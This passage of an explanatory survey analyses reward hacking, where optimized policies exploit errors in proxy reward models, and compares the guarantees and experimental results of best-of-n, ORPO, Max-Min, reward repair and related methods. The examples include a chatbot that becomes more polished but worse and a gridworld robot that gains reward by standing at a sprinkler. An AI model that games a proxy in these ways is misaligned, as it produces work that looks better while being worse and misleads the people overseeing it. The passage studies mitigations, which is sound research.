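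The theory explains why best-of-n did so well. When every answer is either right or wrong, an optimal policy can choose evenly among the correct answers. All its nonzero weights are then equal, so C∞ equals C, and best-of-n with a suitable n is nearly optimal. The tasks therefore didn't test the case where InferenceTimePessimism should have its largest advantage. Caution was also unnecessary on one GSM8K question the researchers examined. The best correct answers scored higher on ARMO than any incorrect one, so best-of-n with enough draws would always be right.

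They also tried open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 128 questions and five repetitions were too few to distinguish between the methods. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) later ran a test of this kind with a separate reward model as the target, so answer quality could vary by degrees. Best-of-n eventually overoptimized. InferenceTimePessimism avoided that but stopped improving early, and the same happened on the math and multiple-choice tasks. Protecting against the worst case therefore limited improvement when the proxy was reliable.

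### When only the ranking counts

The conclusion changes under the measures that Sriraman and Block prefer. They measure the result by its win rate against ordinary answers, with ties counting as half, and the proxy's error by how often it ranks two answers wrongly, which is called the pairwise error and written η here. They argue that people usually judge language models by comparing two answers, and that it's unclear what a numerical rating means if nobody ever observes one.

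The win rate limits how much a terrible answer can lower the result. In the five-answer example, the win rate is 75% for best-of-4 and 46% for best-of-64. If answer E had a rating of −1,000 instead of 0, the average rating would fall sharply, but both win rates would stay the same, because E already loses to every other answer.

For this measure, Sriraman and Block prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

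n·η·log(1/η) + (the comparison policy's excess probability).

The excess is the part of the comparison policy's probability that lies above n/log(1/η) times the reference probability. The first term grows with n because selection can multiply the frequency of misranked answers by up to n. At a suitable n, the regret is about √(η·χ²), where χ² is the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence. A proven lower bound on the regret of every method matches this up to a logarithmic factor. So if the company cares about the win rate, well-tuned best-of-n is no longer at a disadvantage.

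The first term still grows without limit as n increases. Sriraman and Block avoid this with top-fraction selection, which chooses from the best N/M of N draws. The weights never exceed about M, so further draws don't weaken the guarantee. This rule is also simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, whose regret on win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger, even with the best β.

None of this guarantees a near-optimal average target, because Sriraman and Block construct problems with arbitrarily small pairwise error and arbitrarily large regret in average target. A small squared error doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Suppose half of all answers have the top rating, and the ratings of the rest differ from one another by at most ε/2. A proxy that randomly adds ε to each rating or subtracts it has a mean squared error of ε², but it misranks at least one pair in sixteen, however small ε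 is.

The company should therefore choose its measure according to how much harm a bad answer could do. The win rate is reasonable if a bad answer only means the user has to try again, but the average target is better if a bad answer can cause serious harm, and the weaker guarantee for best-of-n still applies there.

### Why small errors are safe for some distributions and not others

InferenceTimePessimism limits how strongly the policy selects. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied policies that are fully optimal for the learned proxy. They proved that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

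Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the exact statements. The error, written δ here, is the mean absolute difference between proxy and target, as a share of the target's range. The regret is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A data distribution is safe if every proxy with error at most δ leads to a regret below a chosen limit L. When the distribution gives every state and action some probability, a small enough δ makes it safe. For a single question with a single answer, it suffices that

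δ < p·L/√2,

where p is the probability of the rarest answer. If p is one in a million and L is 0.1, the error must be below about 7 parts in 100 million. Fluri and colleagues show that their general condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so better mathematics can't relax it much.

If the error bound is δ = 0.001 and some bad answers have a combined probability below 0.001, a proxy can give those answers the top score and score all others correctly. Its mean squared error is then below 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the proxy returns a bad answer every time.

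The two results are consistent because they fix the data distribution and the error in different orders. Once the distribution is fixed, the error can be made small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. But for any error fixed in advance, there is a distribution in which some bad answers have a probability smaller than that error. The guarantee of Huang and colleagues doesn't depend on the rarest answer's probability because selection is restricted, so only the coverage of the comparison policy matters.

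Fluri and colleagues found that the common ways of restricting a policy don't fully solve the problem. The standard method of training on human preferences uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy, but they prove that high regret is still possible if, for every prompt, some bad answer has a low enough reference probability. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the KL penalty on a rare answer grows too slowly to offset its possible error.

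For some tasks, no choice of training data is safe. Suppose there are at least 1/δ bad policies, no two of which produce any of the same outcomes. The probabilities of their outcomes in the training data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's outcomes have a total probability of at most δ. With δ = 0.001, a thousand such policies are enough. Lukas Fluri suggests that a chatbot could easily have that many, because it can give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

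These worst-case results don't estimate how often training would produce such a proxy. Fluri expects learned reward models to do better than the worst case, as deep learning often does, but leaves open how many failures seen in practice come from such proxies.

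## Which policies make the best use of the guarantee, and how did they perform?

A company that knows only a correlation can do better than pick a value of n for best-of-n. It can look for the weights with the largest guaranteed improvement over ordinary answers. The guaranteed gain is

r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²),

where z is the proxy gain and c is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For a given z, the guarantee is best when c is as small as possible. The smallest possible value is c = z, which makes the second term vanish. This happens only when the weight is a straight-line function of the proxy:

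w = 1 + zU.

The target gain is the average of (w − 1)V. With linear weights, this equals z times the average of U·V, which is the correlation r, so the gain is exactly r·z. This holds for every target with correlation r, even if the proxy badly overrates some rare answers, because r already includes any damage those answers do under linear weights.

Linear weights are easy to produce. The company draws an ordinary answer, accepts it with probability

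(score − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score),

and draws again if it rejects it. In the five-answer example, this means never accepting A, accepting B, C and D with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and always accepting E, the answer with the best score and the worst rating. Each accepted answer takes 2.6 draws on average. E's share rises only from 1% to 2.6%, and the average rating rises from 2.49 to 3.25. That is a gain of 0.67 standard deviations, which equals r·z = 0.904 × 0.737.

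### Where the weights reach zero

Weights can't be negative, which limits z. If the lowest value of U is −a, then 1 + zU stays nonnegative only for z up to 1/a. This limit is 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a uniformly distributed proxy and 1 for an exponential one. At these limits, with r = 0.9, the company can secure a gain of exactly 0.52 with the uniform proxy or 0.90 with the exponential one. A normal proxy has no lowest value, so exactly linear weights allow no positive z.

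The company can avoid this problem by using each answer's rank as the proxy instead of its score. Ranks are uniformly distributed, and best-of-2 gives answers weights that are linear in rank. So if no scores tie, best-of-2 raises the target by exactly 0.58 times the correlation between target and rank.

To go beyond the limit, the company has to set the weight to zero wherever the straight line would be negative. For any proxy gain, the weights with the smallest c then have the form

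w = max(0, b·(U − t)),

where t is the cutoff and b makes the average weight 1. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, aims for weights of the same form. Because they are no longer exactly linear, part of the weight is uncorrelated with the proxy, and a target can be bad exactly where that part is large. The risk comes back gradually. For a normal proxy with r = 0.9, a cutoff at −2 affects only 2% of outcomes, and the guaranteed gain is 0.42, compared with a predicted gain of 0.44.

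The next table gives the best cutoff for a normally distributed proxy. The third column shows the guaranteed gain, and no policy of any kind has a larger one.

| Correlation r | Outcomes with weight zero | Largest guaranteed gain, any policy | Largest guaranteed gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 61% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
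| 0.99 | 93% | 1.62 | about 1.6 |

With a good proxy, best-of-n is almost optimal by this standard. At r = 0.9, best-of-8 guarantees 0.80 standard deviations, and the best possible policy guarantees 0.81. A company that needs a larger guarantee therefore has to learn more about its target.

### What a policy cannot reweight

So far, the policy could set the weight of every outcome freely. A chatbot can't do this, because users choose the questions and the policy only chooses among answers, so the weights must average 1 for each question separately.

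Let h be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from differences between answers to the same question. The rest comes from differences between questions, which the policy can't exploit, so z²/c² is at most h. An improvement is guaranteed only if r² + z²/c² exceeds 1, so no policy has a positive guarantee unless h exceeds 1 − r². That threshold is 19% when r = 0.9 and 75% when r = 0.5.

This explains how Laidlaw and colleagues could construct, for every correlation below 1, an environment where no policy has a positive bound. Their construction for r = 0.5, which has three equally likely outcomes, has an h of only 25%, and the one for r = 0.9 has an h of about 0.1%. In the r = 0.9 construction, the proxy predicts the target very well, but almost entirely by separating good situations from bad ones. A reward model could do the same by giving high scores to answers to easy questions, since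 those answers tend to be better. That raises the correlation without helping anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

The company can fix this by subtracting each question's average from both the scores and the ratings before computing the correlation. In the three-outcome example, this raises the correlation from 0.5 to 1 and gives the policy that improves the target a positive guarantee.

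Tasks with many steps are harder. A policy for self-driving cars chooses accelerations, but the simulator determines which traffic conditions follow, so most weight functions can't be achieved by any policy. Nobody can write down the best achievable one, so the policy has to be found by training.

### ORPO

Laidlaw and colleagues call their training method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. It maximizes

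average proxy − λ·√(chi-squared divergence),

with λ = σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Apart from constant factors, this is their lower bound on the target gain. If the policy could set its weights freely, the choice between this bound and the sharper angle-sum bound would hardly matter. With a normal proxy and r = 0.9, the weights that maximize ORPO's objective also have a guaranteed gain of 0.81.

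The divergence in this formula compares occupancy measures, the shares of time that the two policies spend in each state and action. Language model training usually compares the probabilities of actions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in tasks with many steps, whichever standard divergence it uses and however it scales that divergence.

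The proof uses an environment where one state has a high target and a low proxy. A policy that leaves this state moves to one with a low target and a high proxy, and never returns. Suppose the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step, and the optimized policy with a probability of 2%. The action probabilities barely differ, with a KL divergence of 0.004 nats per step in that state. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the good state falls by a third, so the proxy rises while the target falls. A penalty on occupancy measures would reflect this change, because it depends on where the policy spends its time.

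For a chatbot that gives one answer per question, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and the model's own probabilities give the weights. In other tasks, ORPO has to estimate the weights with a second neural network, the discriminator. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy and the reference policy each run in the environment.
2. The discriminator learns to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs log w.
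3. ORPO estimates the chi-squared divergence from these outputs and subtracts (λ/√(chi-squared divergence))·(w − 1) from the proxy reward of each state and action.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy using the adjusted rewards.

The exponential in w = e^(log w) makes this procedure unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the adjustment to each reward and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate the divergence. Training crashed without the cap. These measures make the theorem apply less directly, because its bound depends most on the largest weights. An outcome that makes up less than 1% of the policy's behavior can be left out of the estimate even if its weight is very large.

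### How ORPO performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in the five environments where they had found reward hacking. For traffic, the reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving. For insulin dosing, it imitated a conventional controller, and the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin over the patient's health. For the pandemic, it imitated a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and the proxy left out political cost. The chatbot had 1.4 billion parameters, its proxy was a reward model with 70 million, and its target was a reward model with 8 billion. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

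The table gives the median target over five training runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
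| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as above | 7.62 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the target | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Comparing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference for glucose. The KL penalty on actions did no better there than the reference policy, while the KL penalty on occupancy closed most of the gap to training on the target. Replacing KL with chi-squared made much less difference. The KL penalty on occupancy did better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator and almost as well for traffic and glucose. Chi-squared was clearly ahead only in the gridworld, where it beat the policy trained on the target, so the last row isn't a true upper limit.

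For the chatbot, the two penalties had similar medians, but the KL penalty was less reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' answers with those of the reference model. With the chi-squared penalty, all five runs won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons. With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one run won only 12%, a clear case of reward hacking.

These results depend on the right penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the target. In the traffic simulator, the median at the best strength was −1.15. At half that strength the median was −1.35, but some runs collapsed, and at a quarter it was −54.35. A penalty that is too strong can also do harm. For glucose, five times the best strength gave −113.3, worse than the reference policy.

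A company that can't measure its target would have to calculate λ from the correlation. In the four environments other than the chatbot, the best chi-squared penalty had λ = 0.2σ, which the theorem prescribes only for a correlation of 0.98. The experiments therefore show that a well-tuned penalty works, but they don't test a penalty calculated from the measured correlation.

### Max-Min

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the angle-sum bound as its training objective. Its method, Max-Min, treats training as a game in which an adversary picks the worst target with correlation r and the policy is trained to do well on that target. The worst target has an explicit formula, so the adversary needs no training, but Max-Min still needs a discriminator to estimate the weights.

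Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the discriminator in the original ORPO code had a loss of about 1.4 throughout training in the traffic simulator. A discriminator that gives even odds on every example has a loss of 2·log 2, or 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator for glucose and found it accurate. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained the discriminator for much longer in each round, which brought the loss in the traffic simulator below 0.2 but raised the total training time from 5 to 10 hours for traffic and from 7 to 37 hours for glucose. They also prove that, if the weights have fixed upper and lower limits, the error in the estimated weights shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the sample size grows. At that rate, halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples.

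To choose r, they trained a policy for each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest worst-case return, which is the lower bound calculated with that same r. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't use the target. But r is a property of the proxy and the target, so the company can't choose it. If the true correlation is lower than the selected r, the bound may not hold.

In the table, "ORPO, longer" means ORPO with the longer discriminator training. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations, and the reference policy's is 0.

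| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected r | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst case, ORPO | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| Worst case, ORPO, longer | −13,500 | −4.5 million | −8.8 | −1.09 | not tested |
| Worst case, Max-Min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |
| Target, reference | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79,700 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
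| Target, ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49,700 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| Target, ORPO, longer | −799 | −11.06 | −48,300 | 7.96 | not tested |
| Target, Max-Min | −750 | −11.01 | −48,200 | 8.24 | 16.32 |

Max-Min has a better worst-case return than the original ORPO in every environment, as expected, because Max-Min trains on this quantity and ORPO doesn't. Performance on the actual target is a fairer comparison. ORPO did better on it for traffic, the gridworld and the chatbot, while Max-Min did better for the pandemic and glucose. In the pandemic simulator, the original ORPO did worse than the reference policy.

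Longer discriminator training improved ORPO's worst-case return in all four environments tested. In the traffic simulator, it also cut the time ORPO spent in situations that the discriminator classed as impossible under the reference policy, from 0.04% to 0.02%. Max-Min spent no time in them. The worst-case figures exclude these situations because no correlation limits how bad they can be. Longer training improved results on the actual target in the pandemic and glucose environments but worsened them in traffic and the gridworld.

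All the worst-case returns in the table are negative, so none of these policies was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. An exact optimizer of the Max-Min objective would never end below 0, the reference policy's value. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tests, training started from the reference policy, so Max-Min training lowered the objective it was meant to maximize.

The results for the other values of r confirm that training often failed to maximize the objective. Across four environments and nine values of r, 23 of the 36 Max-Min policies had a lower average target than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This happened in all four environments at r = 0.1, where maximizing the objective requires the most caution. Errors in the estimated weights are a likely cause. The pandemic figure for ORPO implies that the average weight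 under its policy was about 50 trillion. Batches of a few thousand samples are too small to measure such a number, which comes from the discriminator's extrapolation.

Some of the published figures also contradict one another. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits any target's gain to c standard deviations. Max-Min's proxy gain and worst-case return imply that c was about 1 for the chatbot and 240 for glucose, but the paper reports target gains of 5.4 and 6,300 standard deviations. Either the estimated weights are far too small, or the paper divided the gains by the wrong standard deviation. Either way, the worst-case returns for these two environments aren't valid lower bounds.

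The two papers also report different results for ORPO. In the gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues report a target value of 8.6 for λ = 0.025 and 8.0 for λ = 0.05. Liu, Sun and Zheng report values below 1 for λ from 0.021 to 0.05, although their main ORPO run reached 9.10. Results this sensitive to implementation details are weak evidence about which objective is better.

### Repairing the proxy

ORPO and Max-Min leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far the policy can exploit it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead corrects the proxy where the policy exploits it. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a hand-written proxy and adds a learned correction. In each round, it optimizes a policy for the current proxy, has people compare runs of this policy with runs of the reference policy, and uses their preferences to update the correction.

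The five-answer example shows why this can be efficient. A policy that maximizes the proxy always returns E, which scores higher than every other answer even though people prefer each of the others to it. Raising the scores of A to D or lowering the score of E would make the proxy agree with these judgments. The method penalizes corrections to the preferred answer, so it tends to lower E's score instead. Once that score falls below 4, the optimal policy returns D, which has the highest rating. A person rating ordinary answers would see E only once in a hundred times, but the optimized policy produces it immediately.

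The training loss has three parts. The first rewards agreement with the stated preferences. The second discourages corrections to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The third discourages corrections to the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. This design suits proxies that are too optimistic, which according to the paper account for most known examples of reward hacking. The method gradually reduces the influence of the last two parts in case the proxy has other errors.

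The paper proves a regret bound for a variant of the method that also explores other policies when comparisons with the reference would provide too little information. For environments with finitely many states and actions, and a target that is linear in known features of a run, the bound guarantees that the variant's total regret during learning matches that of earlier preference-based methods up to constant factors. The evidence that repair needs fewer judgments comes from experiments on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks. The method matched or outperformed both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the proxy, and needed substantially fewer preferences to find good policies.

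The method relies on new human judgments of the runs that the optimized policy produces, not on a correlation between proxy and target. A correlation measured under the reference policy is least informative about those runs. But people have to keep judging as long as optimization keeps finding new errors. If a chatbot can give a harmful answer in a thousand styles, as Fluri suggests, the number of rounds of judging depends on whether a correction learned from one style carries over to the others.

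## What does knowledge of how the target depends on the proxy add?

Under best-of-n, the weight of an answer depends only on its proxy value. The target gain g then depends on the joint distribution only through m(u), the average target among outcomes whose proxy equals u:

g = avg[w(U)·m(U)].

The correlation determines only the average of U·m(U) over this curve, which equals r. In the examples where strong selection did harm, the curve rose over most of its range and then dropped at the highest scores. If a company has reason to rule out such a drop, the same correlation gives it a better guarantee.

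### Linear dependence

The strongest assumption is that the average target is a linear function of the proxy, m(u) = r·u. The slope has to be r because no other line through the origin gives the right correlation. For any selection that uses only the proxy, g is then the average of w·rU, which is r·z.

If the target's expected value rises linearly with the proxy, we can calculate the expected gain exactly, and stricter selection always increases it. With r = 0.99, keeping the top 0.01% of a normally distributed proxy raises the target's mean by 3.92 standard deviations. If we knew only the correlation, we could not rule out a fall of 10.2 standard deviations.

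Jointly normal variables have this property, and so do all variables with elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses. We can write V = rU + √(1 − r²)·E. If U and V are elliptical, the joint distribution of U and E is the same in every direction. At any given U, E is then symmetric around zero, so it averages zero and the target averages r·U.

The average target can stay on the line even when the tails are heavy and the residual depends on the proxy. For example, a t distribution with five degrees of freedom is elliptical and heavy-tailed, and its residual has variance (1 − r²)·(3 + U²)/4 at a proxy value of U. With r = 0.9, the target's standard deviation around the line is 0.38 at a proxy of 0 and 1.15 at a proxy of 5, so single outcomes are much harder to predict at high scores.

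Animal breeders have relied on the linear case for about a century. The breeder's equation is

R = h²·S,

where S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it, and the heritability h² is the slope of the line that predicts offspring from parents. If a farmer breeds from cattle that weigh 50 kg more than average and the heritability is 0.4, the calves will grow to weigh 20 kg more than average. This is the formula r·z before standardizing.

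The psychologist Hubert Brogden found the corresponding result for hiring in the 1940s. By an older index, 1 − √(1 − r²), a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance is only 13% better than guessing. Brogden showed that if performance depends linearly on the test score and the two have distributions of the same shape, the correlation measures how well the test selects applicants. Hiring by this test then gains half of what the employer would gain by hiring on performance itself, however few applicants are hired. Brogden later proposed a coefficient for particular cutoffs that doesn't need these assumptions.

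### Selection that uses more than the proxy

The proof fails if the selection weight depends on anything besides the proxy. Suppose the farmer assigned cattle to pens at random and gave some pens more feed. Breeding from every animal in the best-fed pen could also raise the parents' average weight by 50 kg, but the calves would inherit none of that gain. For parents of a given weight, the line gives the average calf weight across all pens, and calves from the best-fed pen average below it.

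A language model can do the same. Let the target V and the polish B of an answer be independent standard normal variables, and let the proxy be 0.9V + 0.436B. Proxy and target are then jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. This is the strongest assumption in this section, and it makes best-of-n safe at any n. But a policy can still hack the reward by learning to write answers that are 3 standard deviations more polished and 1 standard deviation worse, which raises the proxy by 0.41 and lowers the target by 1.

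Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty falls between these cases. For a chatbot, the exact optimum weights each answer to a question by an exponential function of its proxy score. Because this weighting uses only the score, it would be safe if the target depended linearly on the score for each question. Actual training only approximates this optimum, and it may make answers more polished before it makes them better. In tasks with many steps, even the best achievable policy usually depends on more than the proxy.

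### If the curve is only nearly straight

In the five-answer example, answers A to D make up 99% of ordinary answers and lie exactly on a straight line, but that line doesn't determine where E falls. A company that sees a straight line in its data therefore needs to know how much a small departure from it could lower the target.

Write m(U) = rU + b(U), where b is the departure from the line, and let τ be its root mean square under the reference distribution. The departure has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with U, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the general bound applies to it unchanged:

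g ≥ r·z − τ·√(c² − z²).

This is the earlier bound with τ in place of √(1 − r²). Scatter around the curve no longer weakens the company's guarantee, because selection by score can't favor answers below the curve over answers above it. The five-answer example has no such scatter, so τ equals √(1 − r²) and the bound is no better than before.

If the departure accounts for 1% of the target's variance, τ is 0.1. With r = 0.9 and a normal proxy, the largest number of draws with a guaranteed improvement then rises from 57 to about 1,900. Near-linearity helps a great deal, but unlike exact linearity, it doesn't make unlimited selection safe.

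### Increasing dependence

A much weaker assumption is that m never decreases, so that answers with higher scores are at least as good on average. Best-of-n and top-fraction selection give higher scores at least as much weight as lower ones. Chebyshev's association inequality then shows that selection can't lower the average target.

For the proof, draw two independent proxy values U and U′ and consider the product

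(w(U) − w(U′))·(m(U) − m(U′)).

Both factors are nonnegative if U is larger and nonpositive if U is smaller, so their product is never negative. The target gain is the covariance of w and m, which is half the product's average.

Khaledi and Kochar prove that if the average target increases with the proxy, then among n draws the expected target increases with the proxy's rank. Their proof takes m, the average target at a given proxy score, and averages it over the distribution of scores at each rank, which shifts upward as rank increases. The highest proxy score among n + 1 draws also tends to be higher than the highest among n, so by the same argument the average target of the top-scoring draw never falls as n grows.

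With r = 0.9 and a normal proxy, the correlation alone guarantees a gain of 0.80 standard deviations for best-of-8. If we also assume increasing dependence, every larger n guarantees at least the same gain. The table compares the guarantees, where "nearly linear" means τ = 0.1.

| Draws n | Correlation alone | Increasing | Nearly linear | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
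| 100 | −0.60 | at least 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | −6.72 | at least 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | −27.31 | at least 0.80 | −3.59 | 3.47 |

The guarantees in the increasing column can't get much better, because the target may stop rising as the proxy increases. Suppose the target rises linearly with the proxy up to the proxy's 61st percentile among ordinary answers, then stays at 0.81. Its correlation with the proxy is 0.9, and no policy can gain more than 0.81, which is also the most that any policy could guarantee from the correlation alone. Increasing dependence therefore makes overshooting harmless but does not improve the best available guarantee.

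With a weaker correlation, the target can stop improving almost immediately. For example, a reward model might detect broken answers but be unable to rank the rest by quality. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, and the target is −3 for the bottom tenth of scores and 1/3 for all other scores, which gives the target mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.585, so under linear dependence best-of-1,000 would gain 1.90 standard deviations. The actual gain can't exceed 0.33, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.30, so further draws add almost nothing.

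An average can also rise while disasters become more common. The top-scoring answers might be excellent 95% of the time and dangerous 5% of the time, and still be better on average than mediocre answers that are never dangerous. Khaledi and Kochar's stronger condition rules this out. It requires that, for every threshold, the probability that the target exceeds it increases with the proxy. The probability that the selected draw's target exceeds the threshold then also increases with the draw's rank. The condition holds, for example, if the target is an increasing function of the proxy plus independent noise. If the independent noise is in the proxy instead, there is no such guarantee without knowledge of the tails.

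If the company only wants to avoid a loss, a weaker assumption is enough. Every weight that increases with the proxy is a mixture of weights that keep only the answers above some cutoff. Selection therefore does no harm as long as the average target above each cutoff is at least the overall average. The curve can dip, provided that better answers above the dip make up for it.

Experiments have found real reward models for which increasing dependence fails. Best-of-n selects answers by score alone, so the average target can fall as n grows only if, for some questions, answers get worse on average as their scores rise. The gold-model curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* show such a fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports another on grade-school math problems, where a small reward model's best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79% and dropped to 72% by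 512 draws.

### Known features

A traffic engineer may know what commuters care about but not how much each thing matters to them. Suppose the proxy and the target are both weighted sums of the same known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, but the engineer knows only the proxy's weights.

To derive the bound, first replace the features by combinations that are uncorrelated under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call this whitening. The proxy is then a·f and the target θ·f, where f is the list of whitened features and a and θ are vectors of length 1. The correlation is a·θ = r, so

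θ = r·a + √(1 − r²)·b,

where b is an unknown vector of length 1 at right angles to a. Let s be the vector of feature averages under the optimized policy, and D its length. The proxy gain is a·s = z, and the target gain is

θ·s = r·z + √(1 − r²)·(b·s).

The part of s at right angles to a has length √(D² − z²), so b·s can't be below minus that amount. Therefore

g ≥ r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(D² − z²).

This bound is the same as the general bound, except that D replaces c. D is never larger than c, because no quantity with variance 1 can move by more than c. It is often far smaller, because the weights can vary a lot between outcomes while the feature averages hardly move.

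In the example with polish, the feature averages moved by 3 and −1, so D = √10 ≈ 3.16 and the bound is −1.0, which equals the target's actual change. The general bound uses c, which is 148 for this policy, and allows the target to fall by 64.

Unlike linear dependence, this bound applies to every policy, whatever information the policy uses. It also applies to outcomes that the reference never produces, as long as the weighted sum still describes the target there. The company only has to run the optimized policy and average the features, without estimating any weights on outcomes.

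The bound is weak when the optimized policy moves a feature that hardly varies under the reference policy. If the feature's standard deviation is 0.01 and the optimized policy moves it by 1, it adds 100 standard deviations to the shift, and the bound becomes useless. A feature that never varies under the reference policy has no effect on the correlation, so its weight in the target could be anything. This is similar to the problem of unseen outcomes, but a list of features is shorter and easier to check than a list of outcomes.

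### Linear Max-Min

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* turns this assumption into a training method, Linear Max-Min. Unlike in Max-Min, the adversary can only choose weights on known features. Liu, Sun and Zheng also require the weights to be nonnegative, so the designer must know the direction in which each feature matters.

After whitening, the method requires the transformed weights to be nonnegative, which is not equivalent to that last restriction when features are correlated. The adversary's set of targets may therefore exclude some permitted targets and include some forbidden ones.

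They tested the method only in the traffic and pandemic simulators, because the glucose and chatbot tasks each had a single feature and the gridworld's reward had no natural description in features. For traffic, the proxy used speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, while the target used commute time instead of speed. For the pandemic, the proxy lacked one of the target's features, political cost. The table shows the worst-case gain in standard deviations, first with the adversary limited to the proxy's features and then with the target's features. "ORPO, longer" again means ORPO with longer discriminator training.

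| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, target's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, target's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO, longer | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the features it trained on, Linear Max-Min is the only method with a positive worst case in both simulators. With the target's features, its worst case is negative in both, so the apparent guarantee depended on a wrong list of features. In the pandemic simulator, Linear Max-Min's policy had changed political cost, a feature whose weight the adversary could not set during training. Max-Min's result in that simulator didn't change, because political cost averaged zero under its policy.

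Without any restriction to features, the worst case for Linear Max-Min is −11,900 in traffic and −682,000 in the pandemic, compared with −268 and −63 for Max-Min. A policy trained against a narrow set of targets therefore has little protection against targets outside that set.

Linear Max-Min nevertheless did well on the actual target. In the pandemic simulator it reached −9.90, while the next best method reached −11.01. In traffic it reached −675, close to ORPO's −666 and ahead of Max-Min. An incomplete list of features can evidently still help training, even though the resulting guarantee is false.

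Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest that designers could read the adversary's weights to find a proxy's weak points. The traffic results give some reason to doubt this. During training, the adversary put most weight on acceleration and almost none on the distance between cars, but in the final evaluation the order was reversed.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

Yu and colleagues (April 2026) analyze a case where nobody knows which features are relevant. Each answer is a vector of normally distributed features. The target is a weighted sum of a few relevant ones. The proxy gives these the correct weights but also rewards some irrelevant features, as a reward model might reward length.

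Yu and colleagues prove that plain best-of-n achieves a fixed share of the gain from selecting on the target itself, whatever the number of draws. Their expression for this share simplifies to the correlation r, which is Brogden's result. Extra draws never do harm in this model, so it can't explain the fall in accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured. It only shows how a better method could recover the missing share of 1 − r.

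The method subtracts a penalty from each answer's proxy score, equal to λ times the size of the answer's irrelevant part, and selects the answer with the highest penalized score. If λ is at least the size of the proxy's weights on irrelevant features, the penalized score never exceeds the target. The selected answer therefore falls short of the best answer in the batch by at most the gap between the best answer's target value and its penalized score. On average, this gap is λ times the average size of the irrelevant part, because being best on the target is unrelated to the irrelevant features. Measuring the irrelevant part imperfectly adds a constant to the bound.

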